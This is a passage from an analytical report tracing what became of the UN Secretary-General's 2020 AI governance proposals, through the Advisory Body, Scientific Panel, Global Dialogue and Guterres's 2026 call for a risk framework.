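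In the same speech, Hochschild supported two ideas that are not in the Roadmap's parts on AI. The first was a kind of Hippocratic oath for AI researchers, a pledge to put humans first and do no harm, which he credited to both Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and the Panel. The second was to stigmatise harmful uses of AI, as scientists do with some research in nuclear physics and biochemistry.

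## What became of the proposals after 2020

Guterres convened the High-level Advisory Body on AI on 26 October 2023, three years and four months after he launched the Roadmap. The body differed a lot from the one he had described in 2020 and lasted about a year. Two newer UN institutions have since taken over parts of the original plan.

### Why it took until 2023

The UN's documents on the body do not give a reason for the delay, but together with press reports they make several causes likely.

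In April 2021 the United Nations reported that consultations on the proposed AI body were still continuing, partly on an online platform, after a series of meetings in 2020. Some other parts of the Roadmap had moved faster. For example, the UN human rights office was already coordinating its guidance on due diligence. The AI body was probably harder to set up because someone had to decide which governments and companies would get a seat.

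The technology envoy, who should have pushed for that decision, was absent. Guterres named Hochschild to the post in January 2021 and put him on leave days later, while UN investigators looked into complaints of harassment and abuse of authority, according to Reuters' *UN chief puts technology envoy on leave over harassment inquiry* (2021). Hochschild denied wrongdoing and later challenged the investigators' findings, which were not public. Guterres apparently could not name a replacement while the case was open, according to *UN Signals That the Search for a New Tech Envoy May Be Underway* (2021) from PassBlue, a news site that covers the UN. An assistant secretary-general, Maria-Francesca Spatolisano, ran the office in the meantime with three people from Hochschild's earlier team. Most of the office's money came from European countries and foundations, and its budget ran only to the end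 of 2021.

The second search for an envoy was an open call, which civil society groups welcomed in APC's *Stakeholder position on tech envoy appointment*. Guterres chose Amandeep Singh Gill, who had led the Panel's secretariat with Kurbalija. The United Nations' *Secretary-General Appoints Amandeep Singh Gill of India Envoy on Technology* (2022) dates the appointment to 10 June 2022.

The post was therefore vacant for a little over 16 of the about 40 months between the Roadmap and the new body. Another 16 months passed after Gill's appointment, so the trouble over the envoy's post explains at most part of the delay.

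Late funding may also have slowed the proposals. The UN did not launch the Digital Cooperation Fund, which was meant to help carry out the Roadmap, until October 2023, the month in which the advisory body was formed. The fund's *An Open, Free and Secure Digital Future for All* (2025) lists donors that include the Gates Foundation and four countries that had been in the AI roundtable (Finland, Italy, Switzerland and Singapore).

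Interest in AI had also grown enormously by then. In the United Nations policy brief *A Global Digital Compact* (April 2023), Guterres complained that it was harder to bring a soft toy to market than an AI chatbot. Macau Business' *UN chief proposes global digital compact to mitigate risks of digital technologies* reports that he also repeated his proposal for an advisory body in the brief and suggested that it could meet regularly to review how the world governs AI. Judging by the timing, the sudden success of chatbots probably did more to revive the plan than the consultations had.

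After three years of waiting, the UN rushed the last step, accepting nominations only until 31 August 2023. Civil society organisations wrote to Gill that the period was too short and the selection criteria unclear. The complaint in their letter, Global Partners Digital's *High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), resembles the one Hochschild heard in Berlin in 2019 about the choice of champions.

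### From organisations to individuals

In 2020 Guterres wanted the advisory body's members to be governments, UN entities, companies, universities and civil society groups. An undated text on an ITU website shows that the envoy's office was still working towards a body of "relevant entities" at some point after the Roadmap. But the UN's call for nominations, *Multistakeholder Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*, asked for experts who would serve in their personal capacity. It cites the Roadmap as the body's origin but does not explain the change.

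Guterres appointed 39 people from 33 countries, including government officials, company staff, academics and activists, but none represented an employer. Gill was also a member, and his office provided the secretariat. The UN human rights office, which had not taken part in the AI roundtable, helped run the selection.

The Digital Cooperation Fund's project document, *Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), sets the body's initial term at one year, which the Secretary-General could extend. The first budget was $357,581, including up to $264,263 to bring the members to New York for a two-day meeting in December 2023 and up to $63,317 for help drafting the interim report, due that same month. The members met in person twice more, in Geneva and Singapore, consulted over 1,000 experts, and published their final report in September 2024. The fund now lists the project as concluded.

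The new body looks more like the 2018 Panel than the Roadmap's standing forum. Like the Panel, it consisted of individuals who met for a limited time and wrote a report, and its planners wrote that they had drawn lessons from the Panel. The process that began as a follow-up to the Panel's report ended four years later with another expert report.

There are good arguments for appointing individuals rather than states. Guterres did not have to choose which states to seat, and the members could agree on a text without instructions from governments. They could also disagree without blocking it. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, represents a "majority consensus", and members did not have to endorse every point. This was a workable way to handle disagreement, which the Roadmap had left open.

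However, no member of the body could commit a government or a company to anything. The body also could not serve as the regular meeting place that Guterres had described, where an official from a small ministry might ask how other countries check their benefits software.

### Seven countries and 118 countries

The Roadmap had said that developing countries were largely absent from the prominent forums on AI, without giving a number. The advisory body supplied one. It took seven initiatives from outside the UN and counted the countries that were party to each:

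- the AI principles of the OECD and the G20 (both 2019)
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–2024)
- a declaration by ministers of the Global Partnership on AI (2022)
- a statement by G7 ministers (2023)
- the declarations from the AI summits in Bletchley (2023) and Seoul (2024)

Seven countries took part in all of them: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Another 118 countries took part in none. These include 48 of the 54 countries in the UN's African group, 44 of the 54 in the Asia-Pacific group and 25 of the 33 in the Latin American and Caribbean group, but only one in the Eastern European group. None are in the Western group.

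The first figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the seven countries are the members of the G7 and one of the seven initiatives is a G7 statement, so no other country could have been counted in all seven. The figure of 118 is more informative, because the summits and the OECD principles were open to countries outside the groups that started them. But it also depends on the advisory body's sample, which left out regional initiatives, as well as UNESCO's work and two General Assembly resolutions on AI from 2024, in which these countries had a say.

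Still, the count supports what Guterres wrote in 2020 and suggests that the first of his three gaps had not closed in four years. The second, poor coordination, had arguably widened. Guterres had counted over 160 sets of AI principles, and the advisory body wrote of "hundreds of guides, frameworks and principles". The body's third gap was implementation, which covers both the lack of expertise that Guterres had listed and the failure to turn principles into practice. Here it returned to the Panel's original concerns, criticising the lack of accountability for "deploying non-explainable AI systems that impact others", which describes the woman's benefits case quite well.

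### The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

The advisory body made seven recommendations: a scientific panel on AI, a policy dialogue, an exchange for AI standards, a network for developing expertise, a global fund, a framework for data, and an AI office in the UN Secretariat.

Governments took up several of the proposals in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital issues that they adopted at the UN's Summit of the Future in September 2024. They agreed to create an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance within the UN. They also asked the Secretary-General to propose a UN digital office and voluntary ways to finance AI capacity-building, according to provisions quoted by UNCTAD, the UN trade and development body. The Digital Cooperation Fund's list of the Compact's AI commitments does not include the standards exchange.

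In August 2025 the General Assembly set the terms for both institutions in resolution 79/325. The Assembly appoints the Scientific Panel's 40 members from a list drawn up by the Secretary-General. The panel's summary report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*. The panel could report that benefits software makes more mistakes about older claimants, but it could not tell governments to stop using the software. The guidance promised in the Roadmap would have gone further, though a panel that does not prescribe policy may more easily keep the trust of governments that disagree.

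The Global Dialogue is closer to the forum described in the Roadmap. Governments and other groups meet there to share best practices and lessons learned, a purpose Guterres described in almost the same words in 2020. The first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (Yang, 2026) reports that Guterres named safety, human rights, capacity and transparency as priorities in his opening speech.

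| Institution | What it does from the 2020 proposal | What it does not do | Link to the Roadmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level Advisory Body on AI | Gave guidance to the Secretary-General and the world | Seat governments and organisations, or continue as a forum | UN documents cite the Roadmap as its origin |
| Scientific Panel | Provides the evidence for such guidance | Recommend policies, or bring governments together | Indirect, through the advisory body |
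| Global Dialogue | Lets all governments and other groups share best practices | Advise the Secretary-General as a body with its own members | Indirect, through the advisory body |

The indirect links are fairly solid. IISD's *UN calls for inputs to Global Dialogue on AI Governance* traces both institutions to the advisory body's recommendations, and the advisory body traced its own origins to the Roadmap. These links do not show that anyone designed the Dialogue with the 2020 text in mind. Most international forums share best practices, so the similar wording may be coincidental.

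Another task from 2020, spreading the work of UN agencies, does not clearly belong to either institution. It may have passed to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which replaced the envoy's office after an Assembly decision in December 2024, according to CADE's *UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies established*.

The Dialogue has done the most to bring in absent countries. Guterres said in November 2026 that 111 of the countries at its first session had never taken part in any discussion on AI (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*, 2026). This cannot be literally true if UNESCO's members had all discussed AI ethics five years earlier. But if he meant roughly the 118 countries from the advisory body's count, nearly all of them came to Geneva, though attending a two-day meeting is easier than influencing what happens afterwards.

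Progress on building capacity looks slower. Guterres has proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building, but he was still arguing for it at the end of 2026, more than two years after the advisory body recommended a fund.

### Ethical standards

The Panel's demand for ethical standards had its clearest result in UNESCO, whose member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in 2021. *A Global Architecture for Artificial Intelligence*, a UN University paper, reports that all of them signed it. The Recommendation is not a treaty, so governments are not legally bound to follow it.

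The AI roundtable deserves little credit for UNESCO's text, because member states had commissioned it before the group first met. At most, the roundtable helped UNESCO publicize the draft.

The General Assembly then adopted two resolutions on AI in 2024, one in March on safe and trustworthy AI for development and one in July on capacity-building. South Centre's *Global Digital Compact* (2025), a policy brief from an organisation of developing countries, describes these as the UN's first truly global efforts to regulate AI, apart from UNESCO's. Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states, so "regulate" overstates what they do.

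By 2023, agreement on principles was no longer the main problem. Guterres wrote in his policy brief that the many sets of AI principles had much in common, including calls for AI to be transparent, accountable and under human oversight. He also wrote that companies were racing to sell AI products before their outputs were explainable. In effect, he was reporting that developers had not built the explainable systems Recommendation 3C had asked for four years earlier.

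The former champions also kept working on these subjects. In April 2023 the Future of Life Institute collected proposals from 25 organisations for the Compact. The resulting document, *Multi-Stakeholder Consultation on AI Governance for the Global Digital Compact* (2023), has separate parts on explainability, accountability and the duties of independent third parties.

### Autonomous weapons

The Panel's sentence on life-and-death decisions had raised the question of weapons. Governments limited the Compact to "the non-military domain", so that question stayed in the arms talks that Guterres had mentioned in the Roadmap.

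Guterres was still pressing for a treaty six years after the Roadmap. On 24 November 2026, he told the Security Council that governments should urgently start negotiating a legally binding instrument, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He also said that current wars had become proving grounds for AI-enabled targeting.

A binding rule would have to define "delegated", which the Panel had not done. Otherwise armies could comply by having an officer approve each target within seconds.

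The arms talks have no visible link to the roundtable. They began before the Panel was set up, and the United States, China and Russia, the governments whose agreement matters most, were not in the AI group.

### Audits and the call for a global framework

No UN scheme for auditing or certifying AI systems appears to exist as of early December 2026. The advisory body's closest proposal was a standards exchange, which would keep a register of definitions and of standards for measuring AI systems. The body observed that standards organisations use terms such as fairness, safety and transparency without agreed definitions. The same problem arises with the benefits software, which treats younger and older claimants alike by one measure and differently by another. A register would help an auditor find both measures, but it would not settle which one to use or provide for inspection of the software.

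In November 2026, at an AI safety summit that the UN and Barbados hosted in Bridgetown, Guterres went considerably further and called on governments to begin talks on a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework". It would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, and independent evaluation and oversight of advanced AI models. He wanted governments to develop it within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

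In 2020 he had offered an exchange of views on compliance. Independent evaluation is much closer to the audits in Recommendation 3C, but no report of the speech mentions the Panel or the Roadmap, and a more obvious cause of the proposal is that AI developers had themselves begun to warn about their systems. The proposal also has a different target, the most advanced models, and would never reach the fairly simple statistical program that a welfare agency may use.

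For ordinary systems, the Scientific Panel has so far offered advice on testing. In a brief published the day before the summit, it recommended that countries test AI systems in their own languages, because models perform worse and can be less safe in many languages. This advice would help a welfare agency whose claimants write in a language the software handles badly, if the agency has staff who can run the tests.

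Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, went further on accountability than the UN texts do. Asked whether an AI company should pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank, she said yes. She also wanted the power to cut off a model in an emergency to be a condition of buying it. A government can write that condition into a contract without waiting for a treaty, but a small country may not have the bargaining power to get a large company to sign.

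It is too early to tell whether governments will take up the framework. According to Xinhua, the summit's own Call to Action mainly urged governments, companies and foundations to invest in AI capacity in the Global South. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will be in office for most of the year he has asked for.
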